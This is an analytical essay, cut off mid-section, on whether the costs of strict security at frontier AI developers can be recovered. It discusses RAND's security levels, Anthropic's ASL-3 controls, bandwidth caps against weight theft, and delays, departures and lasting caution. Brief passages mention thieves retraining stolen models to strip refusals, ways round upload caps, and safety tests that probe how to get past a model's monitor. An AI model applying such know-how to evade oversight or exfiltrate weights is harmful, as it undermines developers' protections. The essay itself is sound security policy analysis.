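# Whether the costs of excessive security at AI developers can be recovered

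## What security at an AI developer involves, and what it means to recover a cost

Security at an AI developer is the set of technical controls, physical barriers and staff rules that keep outsiders and disloyal insiders from copying the company's models and unpublished methods. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Strict security costs money and slows work. Supporters of stricter security often reply that these costs are temporary, while nobody can take back a stolen model. Whether the costs are temporary depends on the specific measures and on what counts as recovering a cost.

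### What a thief would want

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are stored in files, which total a terabyte or more for a frontier model. Someone who copies the files can run the model if they also have its architecture, meaning its structure before training, which they may be able to infer from the weights. The developer's monitoring and usage limits don't apply to the copy, because it runs on somebody else's machines. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND explained the appeal of stealing weights by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training had cost an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three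 quarters of a word). RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models, such as a better architecture, a way of cleaning data, or a technique that makes a finished model cheaper to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to these methods. It cites an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year, so a rival who steals these methods can make up for a shortage of chips.

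A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Methods are also much harder to guard, because a person can remember a method but not a terabyte of weights. Participants in the 2026 study's workshop thought an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Some secrets lose their value within weeks because other people discover the same thing independently, and some keep it for years.

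### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

RAND's 2024 study grades security from SL1 to SL5 by the attacker it should defeat. Each level is based on a rough estimate of the people, time and money such an attacker would put into a single operation.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
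| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, the developer's own employees | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND places employees at SL3 despite their small budgets because they already have access. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attacker assigned to its level (at SL2 and SL4, most of that attacker's operations), but for SL5 RAND requires only that one could plausibly claim this. In mid-2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concerns a draft standard for reaching it.

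A developer can protect different assets at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at SL4 and its algorithmic secrets at SL2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

### What changes in a researcher's day

For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures a system would need. These are benchmarks and don't describe what any particular company does. At SL1 and SL2 the measures are good corporate practice, and a researcher would hardly notice most of them. They include hardware login keys, prompt software updates, encrypted disks, and keeping weights on servers and never on laptops.

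Under the SL3 benchmark, by contrast, nobody has direct read access to the weights, not even authorised staff. A researcher who wants to know why a model keeps making a certain error would ordinarily load the weights and probe them, but under SL3 the researcher has three options. The first is a vetted interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. The second is to run any code on a server with an outbound bandwidth limit, which caps how much data can leave. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, so a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to get out. (RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, but a tenth of the file would still take about 28 years.) The third is an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for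 debugging models and studying their inner workings, fit none of these options because the software is designed for full access to the weights.

SL3 also allows at most 100 people to run their own code under the output limit, 50 to use the isolated network, and 20 to copy the weights. Permissions expire and must be renewed. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Sensitive actions require a security review first, which RAND concedes may add a significant delay. The company runs background checks on all employees and rescreens those with access to the weights every six months.

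At SL4, a change to the code that touches the weights waits at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that several people can see it and object. Staff keep phones and other personal devices away from the protected machines, and devices with access run only approved applications. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code, so the developer would have to secure them at great effort or build its own. SL5 puts the weights, except those in production use, behind an air gap, with no network connecting them to the outside. At this level, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers facing a critical fault in production may not plug in an outside device to diagnose it.

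Protecting methods affects more of employees' ordinary work than these measures for protecting files, because methods are also in documents, chat messages and people's heads. The main tool is compartmentalisation, which limits each employee's knowledge and access to what their task requires. In the 2026 benchmarks it begins at SL2 as an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At SL3 it becomes a formal system of authorisation lists, codewords and separate non-disclosure agreements, with software that watches for unusual behaviour by staff and a ban on using personal devices for AI research. At SL4 encryption separates the compartments. Employees report certain relationships, submit publications for review, follow strict rules on foreign travel, work remotely only from approved fixed locations and pass a screening when they leave a secure workspace. SL4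 also forbids AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, which would hinder a programmer more now than a few years ago. At SL5 remote work on the secrets ends, nobody may belong to two of the top compartments, and the benchmark includes living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out the rule against belonging to two compartments as especially hard on AI research, because people in the field often need to combine ideas from several areas.

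So the burden rises unevenly. The 2026 study describes it as minimal at SL1 and SL2, noticeable at SL3, and expected to reshape how organisations operate at SL4 and SL5. Any serious dispute about too much security is therefore about SL3 and above, where the experts disagreed. In 2024 their estimates of the expense and necessity of SL4 and SL5 measures varied widely. Some insisted that weights are not secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens; others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. By the 2026 study the disagreement had narrowed somewhat. Those who pressed for strong security and those who stressed its expense mostly agreed that it was both needed and expensive, but they differed over whether the need justified the expense in a given company.

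These are judgements, and neither study measured how much the rules slow research. The 2026 panel was also weighted heavily towards security specialists, and one of its 20 participants had AI research listed as an expertise. The 2024 study drew on a broader group of 32 people, including 14 current employees of frontier companies, though eight of those 14 worked in security.

### Over-securing

Over-securing means applying more security than the model and the threat turn out to have warranted. If a developer ran at SL4 for two years and SL3 would have kept out everyone who tried or would have tried, the cost of over-securing is whatever SL4 cost beyond SL3. By definition, this surplus security prevented no theft, so if preventing theft was its only purpose, its cost brought no benefit.

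Whether a developer over-secured depends on how events turn out, so a developer can over-secure and still have decided well. One that sees a one-in-five chance of a determined state attack may be right to prepare for it, but it will have over-secured if the attack never comes.

It is also very hard to know whether security was excessive. If a developer with strict rules sees no theft for a year, it may be that nobody was interested, that the defences deterred attackers, or that attackers tried and failed without anyone noticing. The rules were surplus only if nobody was interested. Worse, a theft may have taken place without the developer finding out. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer must therefore choose its level of security before it can know whether that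 level is excessive, and it may never find out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

A single figure for the surplus can also mislead, because a company can have too much security in one area and too little in another. RAND stresses that effort against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company might have far stronger network defences than it needs and still lack adequate protection against a bribed employee.

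### Three tests of recovery

A claim that the costs of a security measure are recoverable may mean that the developer can lift the measure, that it can regain its former position, or that money can repair any remaining loss. People easily mistake the first claim for the others. A hypothetical case shows how much the three claims differ.

A hypothetical developer has a two-month lead over its nearest rival. It adopts strict security rules for a year, and its research speed, measured as progress per month, falls to an illustrative 75 per cent of what it would have been without them. At the end of the year it decides that the threat was never as serious as it had feared. It drops all the rules, including the approvals and locked rooms, and within a day its teams are working at their old pace.

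That passes the first test completely. But the developer has made nine months' progress in twelve months, so it now has a lag of three months, meaning it will reach each new capability three months later than it would have. Its rival kept its normal pace, so the developer's two-month lead has become a one-month deficit. Dropping the rules won't close the gap if both companies continue at their normal pace. A manager who sees that the teams are back to their old pace may wrongly conclude that the cost has gone.

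In general, strict rules that hold research at a fraction *s* of normal speed for *T* months produce a lag of (1 − *s*) × *T* months, assuming that progress does not compound. If the developer then goes faster than it otherwise would have by a fraction *g*, catching up takes the lag divided by *g*. Here an extra 25 per cent would close the three-month lag in one year, and an extra 12.5 per cent would close it in two.

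The second test therefore needs a deadline and a price, since almost any position can be regained with unlimited time and money. A cost is recoverable if the developer can regain, within a stated time and at a stated price, the position it would otherwise have held. If the invented developer can buy the extra speed with $500 million of additional chips and staff, its loss is recoverable in one year for $500 million. If the company would have spent that money anyway, however, it has recovered nothing, because without the strict year it would have had both the extra speed and the three months.

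The first two tests can also give different results when a measure is permanent but slows research only temporarily. For example, a rule may prove impossible to remove, but the staff may learn to work around it at full speed.

Suppose finally that the developer does spend the $500 million and is back where it would have been, so it passes the second test. Customers who would have used its next model during the delay still had to do without it, and catching up later doesn't change that. A researcher who disliked the rules and left may have built a career elsewhere. Even if the company has hired a capable successor and its progress hasn't suffered, it can't recover what that researcher would have discovered there. These losses fail the third test. They may be small, and they may fall partly on people outside the company, whose losses don't appear in its accounts.

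## The view that over-securing costs only time and money

The argument for risking too much security rather than too little has five steps:

1. Nobody can recall stolen weights.
2. A developer can lift controls that prove unnecessary.
3. Until it lifts them, they cost it staff hours, equipment and delay.
4. It can later buy back everything it lost in this way.
5. A developer in doubt should therefore choose more security.

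Nobody can recall stolen weights, and how much this matters depends on which harm one fears. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, accepts that a stolen model's value in a contest between countries falls as better models appear, though he thinks the theft might still give the thief years of advantage. He also points out that a thief can retrain the model to drop the refusals its developer built in. Ageing does little to prevent such misuse, because a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

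Supporters can add that security takes far longer to build than to remove. A company can drop an approval rule in a day, but protecting model weights against a state may require new designs for computing clusters and changes to hardware, which take years of trial and correction. A developer that waits until it is sure of the threat may be too late. This is a good reason to prepare strict controls early, though it gives less support for working under them early.

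The argument depends most on the claim that the developer can buy back whatever it loses through excessive security. Let *p* be the amount by which extra controls reduce the chance of a theft, *L* the loss a theft would cause, and *C* the full cost of the controls, including the cost of catching up afterwards. The controls are worth having if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost $20 billion and the controls $500 million. The controls must then cut the chance of theft by more than 2.5 percentage points, and a worried developer might accept with little evidence that they do. If the delay caused by the controls also costs the developer $4.5 billion worth of market position that it never regains, they must cut the chance by more than 25 points. When money can repair every loss, *C* stays small and doubt alone can justify more security. Otherwise, the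 developer has to estimate *p*, which it has little means of doing.

### Conceding the slowdown

Some advocates of the strictest security acknowledge that it would slow research. They fear that China will steal American models and methods, so they want air-gapped data centres, intensive vetting of staff, and researchers working in rooms built for classified material. They also concede that a company adopting such measures alone could suffer for it. If security slows one developer by 10 per cent and its competitors don't slow down, it loses ground to them. Each company therefore has a reason to refuse the measures, even if all of them would be better off under the same rules.

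They answer by considering the country's position instead of the company's. The United States would keep most of its edge if its developers worked at 90 per cent of full speed and kept their advances secret, but none of it if developers worked at full speed and China stole everything. They also expect the US government to demand strict security sooner or later, and they think starting gradually now would disrupt research less than a crash programme later.

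This is a serious argument that the slowdown is worth accepting, but it doesn't show that the lost time can be recovered. It also compares two extremes, losing everything and losing nothing. If instead half of a developer's advances would stay secret without the controls and 55 per cent with them, a 10 per cent slowdown would slightly more than cancel the gain, since 90 per cent of 55 is 49.5.

The same advocates argue that the United States needs a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, to have time to make very powerful systems safe. If so, the months lost to security matter too. A 10 per cent slowdown lasting two years produces a lag of 2.4 months. A country that is a year ahead would keep most of its lead, but a company two months ahead of its nearest rival would fall behind. Someone who thinks the race is close can still favour strict security, but can't treat the delay as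 minor.

### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a decision of this kind in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy tied the protection of each model to what the model could do. The baseline was AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), and the stricter ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied ASL-3. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company explained that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". It also wanted to practise with the protections before it needed them.

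Anthropic said that it "may remove or adjust" the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Its longer technical account, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), also allows for a return to ASL-2, though neither passage commits the company to stepping back down.

ASL-3 added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and Claude helps with the routine ones to save time. Anthropic says that the new rules for code changes add protection "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". This is the most direct statement from a frontier developer on how little such rules can disrupt work, but it covers only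 the code-review rules, and Anthropic provides no measurements to support it. The company also reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent its policy had anticipated. This figure counts all such staff, so it doesn't show how many people ASL-3 added.

Anthropic's account of ASL-3 supports two of the argument's steps, that a developer can adopt controls provisionally and that some controls cause little disruption. But Anthropic didn't claim that the costs were only time and money. The controls were also meant for criminals, industrial spies and ordinary insiders, roughly the attackers that RAND assigns to SL3, and not for states that target the company specifically or employees who can obtain access to systems that process the weights. According to an outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*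 (2026), Anthropic still placed sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope more than a year later, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Its experience is therefore weak evidence about the cost of SL4 or SL5.

Adopting protections early also costs less if later models would have needed them anyway. By February 2026, Anthropic required ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). If Opus 4 never needed the protections, Anthropic paid to build them sooner and run them some months longer than necessary, but they were still useful for later models. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did not require ASL-3, so stricter protection need not spread to every model a company makes, though that is different from removing it where it already applies.

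### Why protecting the weights alone may be cheap

The ASL-3 controls included a limit on outbound bandwidth, which Anthropic described as preliminary and more experimental than the rest. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, noted that model weights are very large files, while most data worth protecting, such as emails and source code, takes up little space. A developer might therefore be able to cap outgoing data tightly enough to stop an attacker in full control of its servers from getting the weights out, while still sending customers their answers.

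The time a thief needs to steal a file is the file's size divided by the capped transfer rate. At a cap of 1 megabyte per second, a 2-terabyte file (a plausible size, since Anthropic describes its own weights as "multi-terabyte") would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The thief would have to use the whole connection for all that time without anyone noticing. Using only a tenth of it to avoid attention would take about 230 days.

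Most employees would hardly notice such a cap, because editing code, reading experiment results and discussing them with colleagues send only small amounts of data out of the protected system. The extra approvals fall mainly on the few people who need to copy the weights. A cap can also have side benefits. Anthropic found that introducing one forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

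The cost depends on how tight the cap is. RAND's example cap for SL3 is 9,000 times tighter than a cap of 1 megabyte per second. The table compares both with a looser cap of 1 terabyte a day.

| Cap on outgoing data | 2-terabyte model | Same model, shrunk tenfold | 10-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's SL3 example) | About 570 years | About 57 years | 25 hours |
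| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2.3 days | 10 seconds |
| 1 terabyte a day | 2 days | 5 hours | Under 1 second |

The table includes the loosest cap because a company has to send its customers their answers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces roughly a terabyte of text a day. A single cap on all of that traffic can't go below a terabyte a day without cutting customers off, and at that rate someone could steal a 2-terabyte model in two days. Splitting the traffic among several data centres, each with its own cap, would help, as would compressing the text before it leaves. In the paper's tests on real chatbot conversations, language models shrank text to about a tenth of its size without losing anything. At that ratio, a terabyte of daily text would fit through a cap of about 1.2 megabytes per second, close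 to the one in the worked example. These estimates suggest that a useful limit is feasible even on the servers that answer customers, but only with extra engineering, and the cap must also allow for peaks in traffic.

A bandwidth limit gives defenders time to detect and stop a theft. If nobody is watching, the thief can finish in 23 days. The limit also covers only data that leaves through the network, so a thief who carries out a storage device avoids it.

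The cap does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. As the table shows, a 10-megabyte document describing a new training method would pass through the example cap in ten seconds. The cap also doesn't stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another company's model, because it has to let those answers through. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns that extracted capabilities from its models in this way.

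The cheapest version of strict security, a bandwidth limit, protects weights from being copied over a network. A developer that also wants to protect its methods needs measures such as compartmentalisation. Evidence that a bandwidth limit is cheap doesn't show that those measures are cheap.

### What lifting the controls leaves behind

A more recent episode at Anthropic shows how a company can end an intensive security effort, and what remains unsettled when it does. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in early April 2026, Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary, because it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left their work on pretraining and reinforcement learning, two main stages of training a model,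 to help with safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

This supports the claim that a company can impose a heavy burden and then end it. The exit criteria probably helped, because each team knew in advance what it had to finish. The reassignment of staff ended for most teams, but many of the resulting changes were meant to last. For example, Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and fewer accounts have standing access to the weights.

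If each of the 150 engineers spent three months on the effort, it took about 37 years of engineering work, which is easy to price and which a company can pay for. The missed research is harder to price. Anthropic doesn't say how much the effort delayed its models or whether it made up the time. The effort may well have been worth it, and nothing suggests that it was excessive, but the teams' return doesn't show that the company recovered what it lost.

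Even if a developer can lift the controls, it therefore makes up the lost time only if it can then work faster than it would have without them. A company may manage this if it has spare money and more chips would speed up its research. But if it already buys every chip its suppliers will deliver and hires every good researcher who will come, it has no obvious way to recover the lost months.

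## The view that some of the costs are permanent

There are three arguments that excessive security can do lasting damage, and any of them could be true without the others. The first is that a developer that can't speed up later never gets back the months it lost to strict security. The second is that researchers who dislike the rules leave and take what they know to a competitor. The third is that an organisation that has learned to be cautious may stay cautious after the rules have gone.

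Most of the people who have described these costs in the most detail want AI developers to protect their models much better than they do now. That makes them more believable when they concede that security is expensive, though they are relying on judgement and have few measurements. The AI companies that make the same point also have a commercial reason to find strict security too costly.

### Lost time when rivals keep moving

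The argument about lost time has three premises:

1. Strict security slows the developer's research.
2. Its rivals do not accept a similar slowdown.
3. The developer cannot later work faster than it would have worked anyway.

If the third premise is false and the developer does catch up, the argument needs to replace it with the premise that being behind for a while does harm that outlasts the delay. For example, customers might sign with a rival and stay, or a rival might be first to build a system that gives it a lasting advantage.

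A slowdown matters most when the leading companies are close together. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. (A company three months ahead would lose its whole lead after six months at half speed.) Given such narrow leads, he thought a company would find it "untenable" to adopt a measure that slowed research or product development by, say, 50 per cent. That figure is only an example, and he doesn't estimate that any particular measure would slow work that much. He adds that most security measures have no such effect, although adopting all of them at once would be quite disruptive. Companies therefore tighten their security bit by bit, as far as they think competition allows, and he expects the result to fall short of stopping sophisticated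 state attackers.

According to Brundage, the delay that security causes matters more than the spending on staff and equipment. Some employees can contribute less when fewer of them have access to the weights, and fewer people look at each research problem when a company divides information among its staff. Weak security can also cause delay, since a breach that ruined a company's reputation would slow it down badly. But if the public never heard of the breach, the company might suffer no consequences, so managers tend to feel the drawbacks of security more sharply than those of going without it.

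AI Lab Watch, a project that assesses AI companies' safety practices, reaches a similar conclusion about SL5, the security level meant to withstand the most capable states. It expects SL5 to be very costly, mainly because it would slow development, and argues that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive. Companies therefore don't plan to adopt it, and AI Lab Watch thinks they would have to coordinate to do so. It bases its view of the costs on conversations with security specialists and says it doesn't know the details. However, it adds that a company with SL5 might become the US government's preferred partner. If that brought money or computing power that rivals couldn't get, strict security might improve the company's position.

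AI Lab Watch nevertheless considers SL3 or SL4 very inadequate for powerful AI. If thieves can immediately take a system that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't spend much effort on safety without being overtaken. A company can thus lose its lead through delay or theft, so protecting the lead means comparing the two. Suppose a set of controls is certain to delay a developer by two months, and a theft would shorten its lead by six months. The controls protect the lead on average only if they reduce the chance of theft by more than about 33 percentage points.

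Anthropic has changed its policy partly because of this problem. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 across the industry, but it won't commit to following that recommendation on its own.

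Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign of the policy at Anthropic, explained the change in more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself. To him, the measures needed to stop the best-resourced states seem incompatible in the near term with developing AI at high speed. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, capabilities that would call for such protection. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

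That would be a far larger slowdown than Brundage's 50 per cent, but part of it comes from the rush to build state-proof security in two years. Karnofsky's judgement doesn't show how much slower research would be once the systems were finished and running.

### How Google weighs the costs to innovation

Google judges separately for each dangerous capability whether the slowdown from security is worth accepting. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a minimum security level for models that reach any of five thresholds. The levels follow the goals of RAND's scale but don't adopt its lists of specific measures. "SL2+" is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-government attackers.

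| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reason for going no higher, or for going so high |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Help substantially with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | Automated defences and adaptation by society mean that higher levels are probably not worth the costs to innovation |
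| Change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically enough to cause severe harm | SL2+ | The harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself, which counts against costly measures |
| Substantially accelerate AI development | SL3 | A theft could have lasting consequences, but the weights alone would provide only part of the acceleration |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities | SL4 | A theft could be catastrophic, which justifies exceptional security despite substantial costs to innovation |

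Google considers harm to innovation at four of the five thresholds. At three of these, it treats the harm as a reason against more security, and at the highest it accepts the harm. This is similar to comparing *p* × *L* with *C*, but without any numbers. Google doesn't estimate how much slower research would be at SL3 or SL4, or claim that the loss would be permanent.

Google also counts losses to people outside the company. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, which announced the framework's first version, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) warned that stronger protections might slow innovation and make AI capabilities less widely accessible. If a developer catches up later, users still don't recover the access they lost in the meantime.

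The framework also makes Google's choices depend on its competitors. Google believes that its recommended levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them, and it may accept weaker security if publicly available models with similar capabilities already have weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of 12 companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors in this way. It warns that the practice could let standards weaken across companies.

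### The effect on safety research

Some safety researchers who want protection against states expect it to slow research a great deal, and to slow safety research more than the work of making models more capable.

The first daily friction they list is waiting. Researchers would need other people's approval before running certain experiments or using certain tools, and would have to wait for somebody to unlock a workspace after a false alarm. These delays would lengthen the time between having an idea and seeing whether it works. Some experiments would be impossible, such as those that export enough data that it might reveal the weights. Researchers could make little or no direct use of the newest models to speed up their work, because nobody would trust those models yet, and the loss would grow as the models improved. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer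 results from other teams. The company might also lose some of the shared sense of purpose that had helped it move fast, because teams would be kept apart and work constantly interrupted.

Safety research would suffer more because there are few general theories of how to make an AI system safe. Much of the work consists of testing the most capable model available, for example by trying a training method on it or looking for ways to get past the system that monitors it. Many people need access to the newest model to run many kinds of experiment, and strict security takes that access away. Studying a model's inner workings could be especially difficult.

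Suppose strict security cuts the speed of capabilities research to 80 per cent and that of safety research to 60 per cent. The developer then needs 15 months to reach the capabilities it would otherwise have reached in 12, and in that time it completes only nine months' worth of safety research. It ends up with an equally capable model that it understands less well. If it releases the model at that point, lifting the rules later won't undo any harm done in the meantime. If both kinds of research slow equally, the developer reaches the same capabilities later, but with as much safety research done as it would have had without the rules.

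The size of this gap is a guess, and a developer has some control over it. It could give safety researchers many of the 50 places that RAND's SL3 benchmark allows on the isolated network. It could also delay a release until the safety work had caught up, though that would mean a longer lag. The researchers who warn about these frictions still consider them small compared with the benefit of keeping a technology that could cause extreme harm out of the wrong hands.

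### Researchers who leave

A researcher who moves to a rival affects the gap between the two companies twice, because the developer loses their work and the rival gains it. This does lasting damage only if the security rules cause people to leave or stop them from joining, and those people go to a competitor where their knowledge is useful. The developer must also be unable to replace them with people who are as good.

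Brundage's other extreme example, alongside the 50 per cent slowdown, is a measure that annoys researchers so much that they all join a competitor or even leave the country. He says a company couldn't tolerate this, but he doesn't predict that it will happen. He does note that employees get annoyed when asked to use a company phone or two-factor authentication for everything, which are mild requests compared with the rules of SL4.

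Brundage also notes that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them. This supports the premise that knowledge travels, but it also means that extra departures do less damage, because the rival would have learned some of what those people know anyway. Compartmentalisation limits the damage further, since employees can reveal only the research they have seen. But it can't stop departing researchers from taking their skill and judgement, which may be worth more to the rival than any single secret.

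Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused development alone, other developers would probably find it easier to recruit. A pause is more drastic than a set of security rules, but both could put off people who want to work where research moves quickly. Staff can also object to haste. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving because he didn't want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control. His complaint was about the race in general, and one resignation is weak evidence of how many researchers would welcome stricter rules.

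### When a measure destroys what it protects

Some rules would exclude even people who don't object to them. Brundage gives the example of requiring everyone at America's frontier AI companies to hold a government security clearance. He considers this unworkable because so many people who are critical to the companies are not US citizens. He also doubts that methods suited to maintaining a decades-old nuclear weapon system would suit AI research, which depends on conversation and wide access. He calls the costs of some extreme measures "potentially infinite" because such measures could eliminate the advantage they are supposed to protect.

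The costs aren't infinite, but the point holds in terms of *p*, *L* and *C*. Suppose a developer's technical lead is worth $20 billion and a theft would wipe it out, so *L* is $20 billion. If a clearance rule drove away the people who maintain the lead, *C* would also be $20 billion. Even if theft had been certain and the rule made it impossible, the developer would only break even. If theft had been any less likely, the developer would lose money by adopting the rule.

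This reasoning works only if the purpose of security is to protect the developer's lead. If the purpose is to prevent misuse of a stolen model, the harm from misuse could far exceed the value of the lead, and even a measure that ruined the developer's competitive position might be justified. People who disagree about extreme security may therefore agree about its costs but worry about different consequences of theft.

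Brundage wrote the essay to argue against those he calls "security doomers", who think that protecting AI from sophisticated states is impossible or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He argues for concentrating on the weights of the most important models, because people rarely need direct access to them, even for a company's own research. He suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, though he thinks some are worth protecting for a while. He also expects shared research to reduce the cost of weight security.

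Brundage's earlier essay, *Why Security Comes First*, is more emphatic and ranks preventing AI theft and tampering as the highest priority in AI policy. He concedes that a company pushing very hard on security alone could give others "a leg up in the market", but he expects that taking security more seriously would help the United States keep its lead overall, despite some delays. His position lends support to the claim that certain measures could do lasting damage, chiefly those that exclude essential people or stop researchers from talking to each other, but little to the same claim about strict protection of the weights.

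### Caution that outlasts the rules

After a company repeals a rule, its staff may keep following it out of habit, asking for permission they no longer need or keeping results within their own team. If this caution slows research to 97 per cent of its normal speed, the company loses about 11 days a year for as long as the caution lasts. The total delay therefore keeps growing after the repeal, whereas it would have stayed fixed if staff had gone back to working as they did before the rule.

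Such habits may last for several reasons. A manager who relaxes a rule may get blamed if a theft follows, but nobody gets blamed when the rule delays a discovery by a month. Employees hired during the strict period have never worked there in any other way. The people who most disliked the restrictions may have left, and they would have pushed hardest to restore open discussion.

A company can be slow to loosen a commitment, as Anthropic was with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and the company adopted it a year later, after what he calls "a very long and effortful process". He complains that many people treated any loosening of the old commitments as dishonourable, without asking whether the change was good. He would like some friction in revising the policy, but less than he met.

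The old commitments also caused problems before they took effect. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the new policy, lists this perverse incentive among the company's reasons for the change.

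But Anthropic did change the policy, and other cases suggest that companies can quite easily loosen written commitments that become inconvenient. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic added the exception for insiders to its ASL-3 security standard at the last minute, presumably because it couldn't have met the standard otherwise. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in companies' safety frameworks had weakened over time without clear justification.

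Executives can rewrite a published policy, but they can't formally end a habit that nobody formally decided on. Yet a security culture is also hard to establish. AI researchers are used to gossiping about their work, and a company that wants them to stop has to keep reminding them. If they are discreet only because of the reminders, they may go back to talking freely soon after the reminders end. For the damage to last, employees would have to stay cautious without being reminded, including those who resented the caution from the start.

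## The view that it depends on how the security is built and who else adopts it

Whether a developer can recover from excessive security depends partly on which measures it adopted, a distinction missing from both of the views described so far. It could lift a cap on outgoing data with little lasting loss, but a rule that only citizens may work on a model might already have driven away colleagues who won't come back. Recovery also depends on competitors, because a delay shrinks a developer's lead only if its rivals are delayed less.

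According to the third view, neither general claim holds. In the formula for the lag, (1 − *s*) × *T*, a good design raises the research speed *s* by exempting most of the work from the strictest rules. Optionality, which means preparing a security level that a developer can switch on quickly but does not yet work under, shortens the time *T*. If rivals adopt the same rules, the developer's lag stays the same but theirs grows.

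In an invented example, a developer thinks it may need the strictest security within the next three years. If it works under strict rules from today at 75 per cent of normal speed, it will be nine months behind after three years. If it only prepares to adopt them, and preparing slows it by 2 per cent, it will be about three weeks behind. If it prepares for two years, then the danger appears and it spends the third year under strict rules, it will be about three and a half months behind.

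### Preparing early and switching on late

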